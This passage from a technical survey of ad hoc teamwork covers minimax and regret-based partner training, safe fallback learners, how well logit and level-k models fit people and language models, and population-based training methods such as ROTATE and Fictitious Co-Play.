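This policy has the highest average payoff of any policy under the prior that is worst for it, and its average payoff under any other prior over the same partners is at least as high. In practice, an algorithm repeatedly moves the prior a little towards partners with whom the policy does badly, then improves the policy a little under the new prior.

In one round of the A/B game with the original two types, the worst prior gives the 0.9 type a weight of 71%. The resulting policy is the maximin strategy described earlier, which plays A two thirds of the time.

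Minimising the largest regret gives a different policy. The learner can earn at most 0.9 with one type and 1.8 with the other, so it loses more by failing to match the second. It plays A only 29% of the time, and its regret is at most 0.50 with either type. With the 60% partner, who is neither type, this policy earns 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the payoff-based policy.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* tested both versions in two games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma of three rounds, with nine hand-written training partners and 512 test partners whose policies were close to theirs. The second was a version of Overcooked with two kitchens, where each soup earns 20 points. The training and test partners there came from separate runs of the same procedure, which gave them varied attitudes to risk and to other players' rewards. These are the results with the test partners:

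| | Dilemma: average payoff | Lowest payoff | Largest regret | Cooking: average payoff | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst prior for payoff** | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| **Worst prior for regret** | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| **Equal prior** | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| **Training with copies of itself** | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

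In cooking, both worst-prior methods beat the equal prior on every measure. However, the payoff version also had a higher average with the training partners, weighted equally (266.9 against 209.7). Training on an equal prior is meant to maximize that average, so a fully trained equal-prior policy would have done at least as well. The equal-prior learner had evidently not finished learning, so some of the advantage must come from faster training rather than better preparation for bad partners. The results also rest on only three training runs per method.

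In the dilemma, the payoff version's largest regret was 9 points, against 4.35 for the regret version. This was because the payoff version's worst prior settled on a partner who always defects, so the policy never learned what to do with a cooperative one.

A theorem extends the guarantee to partners outside the training set. If the training partners form an $\varepsilon$-cover of the real ones, the lowest payoff falls by at most $\varepsilon T^2 r/2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $r$ is the largest reward per step. In the dilemma this bound is 11.25 points, but the lowest payoff starts at 3 and payoffs cannot be negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. In the experiment, the lowest payoff did not fall at all.

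### Partners who would sabotage the task

Like maximin play, worst-case training guards against teammates who want the team to fail. Lauffer, Shah and Carroll (2025) observe in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that agents trained against the worst case in a cooperative task learn to sabotage it, which blocks further learning. For example, if a cook stands in the doorway all day, every policy gets a payoff of zero, so the learner learns nothing from that cook.

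One reply is to restrict the partners. Lauffer and colleagues allow only policies that are optimal with some possible teammate. This excludes blocking the doorway, which is not optimal with any teammate who could otherwise help deliver soup, but it also excludes many boundedly rational partners. In the A/B game, playing A 60% of the time is optimal only if the other player plays A exactly two thirds of the time. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* makes a much weaker assumption, that with every partner some learner policies do better than others, which still allows a partner who ruins nearly everything.

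Another reply is to minimise regret instead of maximising payoff. The cook in the doorway causes no regret, because no policy could have done better with that cook, so the worst-case prior gives that cook no weight. *ROTATE* (2025) combines the two replies by minimising worst-case regret with competent teammates. However, calculating regret requires a best response to every partner. In the cooking experiments these responses were only approximate, which may be why the regret version earned less than the payoff version.

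### Using type models with a fallback

A designer can also keep the type models but protect the learner against errors in them. The simplest way in the A/B game is to give exponential weights the options "always A", "always B" and "do what the two-type Bayesian learner would do". The bound is then 47 points over 1,000 rounds. With the 60% partner, the combined learner's expected total is at least about 753 points, whereas the Bayesian learner alone earns about 603. If the partner is one of the two modelled types, the combined learner's expected total is at most 47 points below the Bayesian learner's.

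Those 47 points are the scheme's weakness. De Rooij and colleagues point out that when one method loses almost nothing, the loss added by combining it with another can exceed everything else. Their algorithm, FlipFlop, avoids this by alternating between follow-the-leader and a cautious form of exponential weights, and its regret stays within a constant factor of the better of the two guarantees.

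Other schemes limit the learner's possible loss relative to one trusted policy. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called phased aggression to learners that see only their own payoffs. The learner mostly follows the trusted policy but gives a small weight to a no-regret algorithm, one whose external regret is sublinear. When it estimates that the trusted policy is doing badly enough, it doubles that weight and starts a new phase. The possible loss relative to the trusted policy is 1 in the first phase and doubles with each new phase, but a phase ends only after the learner has gained at least that much, by its own estimates. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the earlier gains cover all but 1 point of the possible loss in the current phase.

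This version requires the trusted policy to give every action some probability, because otherwise the learner would never find out what the untried actions earn. The maximin policy in the A/B game meets this requirement, but the bound on regret against the best fixed action then allows a loss of about 450 points in a single phase, so the bound is of little use in a game of 1,000 rounds.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a learner that can see what every option would have earned. Over $T$ rounds, its algorithm loses at most on the order of $\log^2T$ relative to a trusted policy, which a designer could choose to be the Bayesian learner. The algorithm also keeps a worst-case bound near $\sqrt T$ and learns quickly when rounds are independent draws. For 1,000 rounds, though, $\log^2T$ is about 48 before constant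 factors, so the advantage over the simple three-option scheme would appear only in longer games. The proof also assumes a limit on how strongly the environment can react to the learner's choices.

Some methods from work on competitive games rely on a model only as far as the evidence allows. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds a cautious model of the opponent from the evidence so far, then calculates how safe its response is before using it. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022) first assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, then updates that belief during play. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) covers games that are not purely competitive and assumes that each opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. In teamwork, a learner could use a test like the one described earlier to decide when to stop trusting its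 types.

Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use types in a way that cannot undermine the guarantee. Their learner has records of past episodes and a set of candidate policies, and must choose one that satisfies a safety condition, such as avoiding collisions. To judge a new policy $\mu$ from records made with an old policy $\mu_0$, it weights each recorded step by

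$$\frac{\mu(a\mid s)\,\pi(b\mid s)}{\mu_0(a\mid s)\,\pi(b\mid s)}=\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\mu_0(a\mid s)},$$

where $a$ is the learner's action, $b$ the partner's and $s$ the state. The partner's policy $\pi$ cancels, so the learner does not need to know it. In the A/B game, if the old learner tossed a coin, the estimate for "always B" counts every round in which the learner played B twice and ignores the rest. With the 60% partner, this averages 0.8 whatever types the learner believes in.

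Such estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Zorzi and colleagues reduce this variation by adding predictions based on the best-fitting type. If that type is wrong, the estimates are less precise but still correct on average. The algorithm accepts a policy only if a confidence bound shows that it meets the safety condition, and returns "no solution" if no policy does. The partner's policy cancels out only if the partner behaves the same way in the new episodes as in the records, without adjusting to the learner's new policy.

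## How closely the models of error fit people and language models

Guarantees that hold against every partner reduce reward when a good model of the partner exists, so a designer needs to know how good the available models are. On average, people's choices follow the logit response and level-k reasoning fairly closely, and a better model can predict most of what these formulas miss. The formulas fit language models less well. Language models' average choices can look human, but a single language model's choice often depends on the wording of the task, which the formulas leave out.

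### People's first choices

The classic test of level-k reasoning is a game in which everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments averaged 36.7. One cluster lay between about 22 and 33, the guesses the model predicts for level-2 and level-1 players, and a smaller one around 50 and above. The clusters are better evidence for level-k reasoning than the average is, because a model with an adjustable number of reasoning steps can match a wide range of averages.

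A good fit in one game is also weak evidence of a good fit in another. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore compared models on pooled data from many earlier experiments. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) used about 17 times as many games. Zhu and colleagues generated two-player games with two actions per player and random payoffs from 1 to 50, and kept only those with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Each of 4,673 people in the United States played 20 of these games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback. This gave 93,460 choices in 2,416 games (counting each player's side as a separate game), or about 39 per game.

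To see how much of this behaviour is predictable at all, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to take a game's eight payoffs and return the share of people choosing each action. They then scored every theory on games left out of the fitting, on a scale they call completeness. Tossing a coin scores 0% and the network scores 100%. The last column below converts their squared errors into a typical gap between the predicted and actual share, in percentage points:

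| Model | Completeness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0% | 29.6 |
| Nash equilibrium | 24% | 40.3 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% | 16.4 |
| Two steps of reasoning, logit errors, risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' errors | 86% | 13.5 |
| The same, with precision and those beliefs varying by game | 96% | 10.4 |
| Neural network | 100% | 8.5 |

Nash equilibrium has a larger typical error than the coin toss because it usually predicts that everyone will make the same choice. (Its completeness score reflects only how well its predictions correlate with people's choices.) Allowing for errors in people's choices removes most of the problem. But it hardly matters which theory supplies the beliefs, since one, two or three steps of reasoning with logit errors all score between 75% and 77.5%, about the same as quantal response equilibrium. So a learner cannot tell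 whether its partner is careless or misinformed by comparing how well these models fit people.

Even a perfect model would be off by about 6.6 points, because each share comes from only about 39 choices. Without that sampling error, the typical error is about 12 points for the best models with fixed parameters and between 5 and 6 for the network. The network removes almost four fifths of the squared error that sampling does not explain. Most of the fixed-parameter models' error therefore depends systematically on the payoffs, in ways that the fixed formula leaves out.

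### Whether a person's precision carries over

The largest improvement came from letting precision, meaning how strongly people respond to a difference in expected payoff, vary from game to game. Zhu and colleagues found that people were less precise when payoffs varied a lot, when reaching an equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and when their own highest possible payoff was large compared with the other player's. They were more precise when some equilibrium gave both players the most they could get.

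The features that Zhu and colleagues selected together explain only about a third of the variation in estimated precision. An index built from these features also predicted how long people took to decide and, in a second experiment, how unsure they felt, but the correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.24).

That second experiment used 500 new games and 1,008 new people. Models fitted to the original data did about as well on the new data. The two-step model with fixed parameters had a typical error of 12.6 points, and the network's was again 8.5. So a single precision value works roughly for new games and people, and a rule that adjusts precision to the game works better.

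A rough estimate of the partner's precision may not be good enough. In the A/B game with doubled payoffs, the learner switched to A on the assumption that the partner's precision had stayed the same. If that precision had fallen by more than about 15%, the switch would have been a mistake.

These experiments also measure the choices of groups rather than individuals. If 60% of people choose A in some game, each person may be choosing A with 60% probability, or 60% may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The logit response fits both groups equally well, but a learner with one partner should treat the two cases very differently, because in the second a single observation reveals what the partner will do next. The earlier tests in Overcooked, where people repeated their habits and Boltzmann rationality did badly, suggest that these models fit individuals less well than their fit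 to groups implies.

### Precision in language models

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated precision for seven language models in two games. In the first, a bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, announces a number that should be at least as high, and decides how high a claim to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who makes a false accusation loses 2 and the accused gains 2. The second was a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 15 rounds, in which the players did not know the number of rounds.

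Most of the bluffing data for two of the models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini, came from the software's default moves rather than the models' answers. Both models often used up their limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, and the software recorded a fixed move whenever an answer was missing. In the prisoner's dilemma, 78% of Kimi K2's moves were missing answers that the software recorded as defections. The first version of the paper praised Kimi K2's strategic timing, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn that finding.

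These are the corrected estimates for the other five models. The bluff rate covers rounds in which the private number was 3 or less:

| Model | Precision, bluffing game | Precision, prisoner's dilemma | Bluff rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0 | 73% |

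A learner therefore cannot infer a model's precision in the prisoner's dilemma from its precision in the bluffing game. The fitted precision of zero in the prisoner's dilemma would mean that the models chose at random, but they cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten, leaving out missing answers. The payoff measure that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used mostly favours defection against a cooperative partner. The logit response cannot represent a player who reliably picks the action with the lower measured payoff, so its best fit is a precision of zero. The estimates for the bluffing game have a similar weakness, because they still rely on payoffs from the paper's first version that the models never faced. These results show that precision is meaningless when the designer has the partner's goal wrong, but leave open whether it would carry over between games if the goal were right.

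Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested predictions on games left out of the fitting, and a constant bluff rate for each model predicted its decisions better than quantal response did. For GPT-4o-mini, the constant rate gave the observed choices a geometric mean probability of about 70%, against 50% for quantal response. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. In the equilibrium they computed, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, so Claude Haiku's bluff rate rose with the card when it should have fallen. Errors that become rarer the more they reduce the player's expected payoff would not produce this pattern.

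The constant itself depends on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description of the game, 67% under a formal description and 65% under a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku stayed between 58% and 59% under all three. Each figure comes from only ten games in which a model played itself. The descriptions also differed in more than tone, since only the original used the word "bluff" and the other two displayed the permitted range of claims each round. Still, a learner that had estimated GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate under the original description would have been badly wrong under either of the others.

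Precision also depends on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word and has nothing to do with reasoning. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model had to work out from the colour of a ball which of two boxes it came from. The fitted precision was 13.25 at a temperature of 0.5 and 8.93 at a temperature of 1. Anyone who runs the model can change the temperature, and the model's partner cannot see it.

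A richer model of the partner's goal may transfer better between tasks. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources. They jointly estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, and its precision, short-sightedness, tendency to repeat itself and rate of random lapses. Parameters fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others. However, the study transferred all the parameters together, so it does not show that precision alone carries over.

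The estimates of the models' goals varied between tasks. All three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in standard questionnaire-style choices, but gave their partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. When the models were instructed to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on that goal was 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another. A learner that inferred a model's goal from its answers to simple questions would therefore expect it to be more generous in the games than it was.

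### Levels of reasoning in language models

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on their games, in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, and the correct reply was to reason exactly one step further, up to ten steps. Three of the models chose the correct action between 71% and 93% of the time, depending on the game. Sonnet did so only 41% to 54% of the time, but it was within one level of the correct action in at least 91% of trials. It usually computed each step correctly and then stopped one step early. Human players are typically thought to take one or two steps, so a level-k model with human parameters would badly underestimate how many steps these partners can take.

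In the other condition, the models saw 30 of the opponent's past actions and had to infer its level. Accuracy now varied widely between games. It was 80% to 91% in a game where players request an amount and earn a bonus for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent, but below 3% in a game about dividing a sum. The games' payoffs may explain the difference, because Zhang and Sarkar generated the past actions with logit errors. At the precision used for these accuracy figures, a level-1 opponent chooses its best action about 35 times as often as the next best in the request game, but only 1.7 times as often in the division game, where the best action is therefore harder to identify from the record.

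This experiment measures what the models can do when prompted to use a certain depth. It does not show whether they use the same depth in every game, and their ability to adjust suggests that they may not.

Teo reached nearly the opposite conclusion with an older family, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, each model mostly guessed one or two numbers. The largest guessed 44.44 at every temperature, whereas people's guesses varied widely. Raising the temperature widened the spread around a model's most common guess but did not produce the separate clusters seen in people. Mixing agents with different settings came closer to the variety in people's guesses.

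In Teo's other game, groups of four shared a pot for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributions benefited the group but each player earned more by keeping its own tokens. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' contributions rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24 at every model size. The largest model contributed more when told that the game might continue indefinitely, but it reduced its contribution in a clearly announced final round at only one temperature. Of the settings Teo varied, instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) had the largest effect on the opening contribution. Cooperative or competitive prompts had no consistent effect overall, though competitive wording made larger models contribute less and smaller ones contribute more.

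Teo concludes that these models hold a fixed level throughout a game and do not learn from what happens in it. The flat contributions support this less strongly than they appear to, because each group consisted of copies of one model with the same settings, and an agent whose teammates keep contributing has little reason to stop. When Teo told the largest model directly what the others contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The use of identical copies less easily explains why the models did not defect in the last round, but Teo notes that another benchmark did find such defection in more capable models.

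### Human averages from unlike choices

The most recent test, *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), compares language models and people on a prediction that equilibrium theory gets wrong. It uses a version of matching pennies in which the row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch. In equilibrium, raising the row player's prize for matching on "top" changes only how the column player mixes, and the row player still chooses top half the time. People choose top more often when the prize is raised, as the logit response predicts. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, 96% of people chose top when the prize was largest.

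Foster tested six language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The first three are recent but not their makers' strongest models. When the prize was largest and the models reasoned before answering, all six chose top between 95% and 99.7% of the time, almost exactly as people did.

With the smallest prize, the two actions are equivalent, and every model picked whichever action was listed first at least 96% of the time. Foster had listed the actions in both orders equally often, so each model's overall average was close to one half. That average again resembles what the logit response predicts, but hardly any of the variation was random. When the models answered without reasoning, the labels also affected their choices. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W.

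Limited reasoning does not explain this behaviour well. In a sample of replies from the harder versions of the game, Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly every time, then argued for a single action. Foster also removed the game and asked the models to choose one option with a stated probability, such as one third. After reasoning, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely option every time the probabilities were unequal, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

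When the models were shown their own past choices, a different regularity replaced the earlier one. Asked to choose each option half the time, five of the six switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, and Gemma chose each option exactly five times in all 48 ten-choice sequences. If errors were independent, the models would switch only half the time. A learner that used only the partner's last move could predict most of these choices, while one that used the logit response would treat them as independent 50/50 choices.

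Access to a random number generator brought all six models within about 3 percentage points of the stated probabilities, on average. In matching pennies, Haiku and Luna used the generator in most rounds and almost entirely stopped responding to their own prize. Gemma rarely used it when the prize was large, and behaved as before. Whether a partner resembles a human player may therefore depend on which tools it has.

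### What the misfit costs a learner

When a person makes a one-off choice, the better formulas typically mispredict the probability by about 12 percentage points. In the A/B game, an error of that size lowers the score by at most 0.36 points a round, and it has no effect unless the partner's true rate of playing A is within 12 percentage points of two thirds. A learner that keeps watching its partner can correct the prediction during the game, so the formula is most useful in the first few rounds and when the task changes.

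For a language model, the logit formula can be off by nearly 50 percentage points while appearing perfect on average. Suppose two players earn 1 point for choosing the same action and nothing otherwise. If a player's partner is equally likely to choose either action, the formula predicts that the player will choose each action half the time, so a learner that relies on this prediction expects half a point whatever it does. If the partner's habit of choosing the first option carried over to this game, a learner that knew the habit would earn about 0.96 points. Human models of error are therefore a reasonable starting guess for how a language model reacts to large differences in its own payoff, but they predict its choices poorly when the payoffs are close.

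A designer could add these habits to the list of types, alongside alternating and sticking to the likelier option. Such habits are simple to describe, and copies of a model share them, so what a learner finds out about one partner may help it with the next. But a learner usually sees only the partner's actions, and it would have to know the order in which the partner read its options to predict actions from the most common of these habits.

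## Whether agents trained on a finite set of partners cope with new ones

A designer who doubts every formula for the partner's behaviour can train the agent with a large set of partners before it meets the real one. The agent learns which responses work, and may not need an explicit model of its partner. But the set is still finite, so the real partner is almost certainly not in it. Training with some partners carries over only partly to others, and how much depends heavily on who the new partners are.

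### From copies of the agent to a varied population

The simplest way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained this way did poorly with people in Overcooked. The usual explanation, which *JaxAHT* repeats, is that agents that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with other partners.

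The A/B game is a simple example of this problem. Two copies of an agent that start near random play soon learn that B scores higher, and they end up always playing B for 2 points a round. The trained agent has never practised with a partner who favours A. It scores nothing with a partner who always plays A, although it would score 1 point a round by playing A too.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues proposed Fictitious Co-Play. The designer runs self-play many times from different random starting points and saves the agents at several stages of training. Ten runs with two agents each, saved at three stages, would give 60 partners. A new agent then trains with all of them. Different runs can lead to different conventions, and the agents saved early in training stand in for less skilled partners.

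The method can produce only partners that self-play passes through on its way to a high score. In the A/B game, every run that starts near random play moves towards B, so no saved partner would favour A, and the new agent would again learn to always play B. Later methods therefore search for variety directly. BRDiv and L-BRDiv look for partners that require different responses, while CoMeDi looks for incompatible conventions and discourages partners from sabotaging unfamiliar ones.

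### Generating the partner that the agent handles worst

All of these methods can create their partners before the agent starts to learn, so the partners may not expose its weaknesses. *ROTATE* generates them during training instead, in a repeated cycle:

1. Keep the agent fixed and train a new partner, along with a best response to that partner. The new partner's objective is to give the agent as much regret as possible while still doing well with its best response.
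2. Add the new partner to a store of all the partners generated so far.
3. Train the agent with partners drawn from the store, all with equal probability.
4. Go back to the first step.

Regret alone would be a poor objective, because it can favour bad partners. Suppose a partner can play X, which earns the team 5 points whatever the agent does, or Y, which earns 1 point if the agent plays A and nothing if it plays B. If the partner plays X, the agent's regret is zero because its choice doesn't affect the score. A partner that maximises regret will therefore choose Y, even though Y always earns the team less.

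The remedy is to give the partner some credit for competence. If $\mu$ is the agent's policy and $\pi$ the new partner's, the simplest version of the objective is

$$\bigl[V^*(\pi)-V(\mu,\pi)\bigr]+\lambda\,V^*(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on competence. In the example, any $\lambda$ above one quarter makes the partner choose X.

Too much weight on competence makes the method generate partners the agent can already play with. Suppose the agent in the A/B game always plays B. A partner who always plays A scores $1+\lambda$ on this objective, and one who always plays B scores $2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the method generates the partner who plays A, and the agent practises the response it lacks. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it generates another partner who plays B, and the agent learns nothing. In experiments, intermediate weights gave the best results with new partners in three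 Overcooked kitchens, while higher weights worked best in the other two and in a foraging game.

A partner can also be competent at the start of an episode and useless later. *ROTATE* gives the example of a robot chef who cooks well in a narrow corridor kitchen but, if anyone comes too close, stops for safety for the rest of the episode. The best response keeps its distance, so the chef never stops and looks competent. An agent that gets too close once can do nothing more and learns little from the rest of the episode. The full method therefore measures regret and competence both from situations that arise with the agent and from those that arise with the best response.

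In a five-step game where a "sabotage" action costs a point and ends the game, partners trained only to maximise regret from the start of the game chose sabotage almost every time in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. The average probability of sabotage was still 0.21 after a competence weight of 5 was added to that objective, but it was close to zero with the full objective.

The main experiments used a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens. In each, the agents met 9 to 13 new partners, some hand-written and some trained by other algorithms. These are the average scores of ROTATE and three of its six rivals, including Minimax Return, which trains an agent against partners that try to lower its score:

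| | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foraging** | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 19.0 |
| **Cramped Room** | 175.1 | 145.2 | 129.0 | 107.9 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 251.7 | 168.3 | 181.6 | 258.6 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 83.2 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 115.5 | 111.6 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 107.0 | 103.5 | 83.1 | 36.3 |

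ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks, where foraging is scored by the percentage of food eaten and the kitchens by 20 points per dish. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, so an agent that has learned to expect no help does well. An agent trained that way fails in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can manage alone.

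An agent with a good average score can still do badly with some partners. With the partner it handled worst, ROTATE earned 79% of the best-response score in foraging but only 34% in Cramped Room. Most competing methods scored even lower on this measure.

### Comparisons with equal computing budgets

The benchmark study in *JaxAHT*, from the same group at the University of Texas at Austin, is less favourable to ROTATE. It covered two sizes of the foraging game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The researchers tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task and chose among them with a separate set of partners. They then trained every method that generates partners for the same number of steps, 195 million on most tasks.

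No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play were the strongest, and each came first on at least one. Fictitious Co-Play, which dates from 2021, remains competitive with later methods designed to correct its limitations, although they have improved on it in some tasks. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled for compute less carefully.

The study also tested whether an agent benefits from explicitly modelling its partner. Two methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, add a network that summarises the partner's behaviour so far. MeLIBA helped substantially in Overcooked, where one cook may need to fetch onions while the other delivers soup. Neither method helped in foraging, and both did markedly worse than an agent without the extra network in the small version of Hanabi. This is probably because an ordinary agent with a memory can learn to track its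 partner when the task rewards it, and the added network's training objective can then interfere.

Some agents trained with many partners did better with a particular test partner than an agent trained only with that partner. Training with varied partners can therefore teach skills that are hard to learn from one difficult teammate. The result also means that methods such as ROTATE can underestimate regret, because the policy they use as the best response may not be the best.

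### Learned partners in training, hand-written partners in the test

The hardest recent test uses a different kind of partner in evaluation than in training. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that adapt by reading a record of their recent play, without any change to their networks. Such agents have adapted quickly to new tasks when working alone. In principle they suit ad hoc teamwork well, since the record contains evidence about the partner.

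Jing and colleagues trained them on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners, which came from Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. One method, Algorithm Distillation, learns to predict the actions of an agent that improves over many episodes with one partner. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from a record of play. A third, AMAGO-Offline, trains directly for reward on the same data. The test partners belonged to four hand-written families that none of the agents had met. These are the average scores, in a version of Overcooked where each player sees only part of the kitchen and wrong deliveries lose points:

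| | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO-Offline | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New partners, familiar kitchens** | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| **New partners, new kitchens** | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

These averages make the agents look slightly worse than they were in familiar kitchens. The first two methods beat random play on average in five of the six kitchens but lost many points in the sixth. In four of the kitchens, the most capable family of partners earned 35 to 40 points even with a teammate who moved at random, and the two least capable families earned nothing with either method. The scores in those kitchens depend more on the partner than on the agent. It is also hard to tell how much a better agent could have earned with the weaker partners, because the comparison is with random play and not with a best response.

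Scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner, although an agent that was working out how its partner behaved should have improved. Showing the agent its partner's actions produced no consistent gain, and longer records and larger networks helped only a little. The choice of training partners is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because agents coped better in the tests of ROTATE, which also included hand-written partners. The ROTATE agents trained by playing directly with partners, whereas these agents learned from recordings.

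### Combining skills from a library

A learner with a library of trained policies may not need to find one that suits the new partner from start to finish. In the algorithm GPAT, which Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams*, introduced, the learner can switch between policies at every step. Each policy $i$ comes from practice with a different team. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the long-run value that this policy's training assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The learner then chooses an action that reaches the maximum in

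$$\max_a\;\max_i\;Q_i(s,a).$$

This rule, generalised policy improvement, is guaranteed to do at least as well as any policy in the library when a single agent's goal changes but its surroundings behave as before. The guarantee does not hold in ad hoc teamwork, because a new partner changes what happens after each action. For example, a stored policy may assign a high value to waiting by the counter only because its old partner brought onions there.

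To reduce such errors, Nigam and colleagues calculate the values from difference rewards. A difference reward is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have received if the learner had chosen its action according to its policy and its teammates' actions had stayed the same. In a foraging task, the learner gets little or no credit when its partner picks up an object, and more when its own action was responsible. The values then depend less on what the old partner did, but they still aren't correct for the new one.

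*Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) reports that GPAT coordinated well when its library held some relevant skills, and could struggle when it held none. In Overcooked, GPAT significantly outperformed the methods it was compared with, but every method was further from the best possible policy than in the foraging and predator–prey tasks. A demonstration with small wheeled robots showed that GPAT can run outside a simulator.

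GPAT does not try to infer who its partner is, so it can respond only to the current state of the task. In the A/B game, the state is the same in every round, so GPAT would make the same choice with every partner, even if its library included both "always A" and "always B". This matters less in a kitchen, where a partner's habits affect where the onions and dishes end up.

### Language models that meet as strangers

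Language models can talk to a new partner, which should make coordination easier. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could exchange up to 50 messages in any format, but had to agree on every move. They were scored on the share of the distance to the goal that they covered.

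Half of the models were nearly perfect when they worked alone with a full map. About a third did significantly worse when they worked alone with the two half-maps. Nearly all did reliably worse when they worked with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone. Small distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones, tended to have the largest drops in performance.

One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because one gave positions as (row, column) and the other as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages did not reveal the mismatch. Copies that practise together in self-play settle such conventions during training, but these copies had not, so each had to work out what the other meant, as it would with a new partner.

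In mixed pairs, it mattered who spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it defined a coordinate system and asked for the missing information, but when it spoke second, it partly imitated its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models that continued without it. o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have given them the route. o3 helped less the longer the weak models had talked before it joined.

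Pairing a model with a more capable partner did not always improve results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did no better with the stronger GPT-4.1 than with a copy of itself, but it did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from its own family. In the pairings Davidson and colleagues analysed, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. Still, testing a model alone, or even with copies of itself, can miss problems that appear with other partners.

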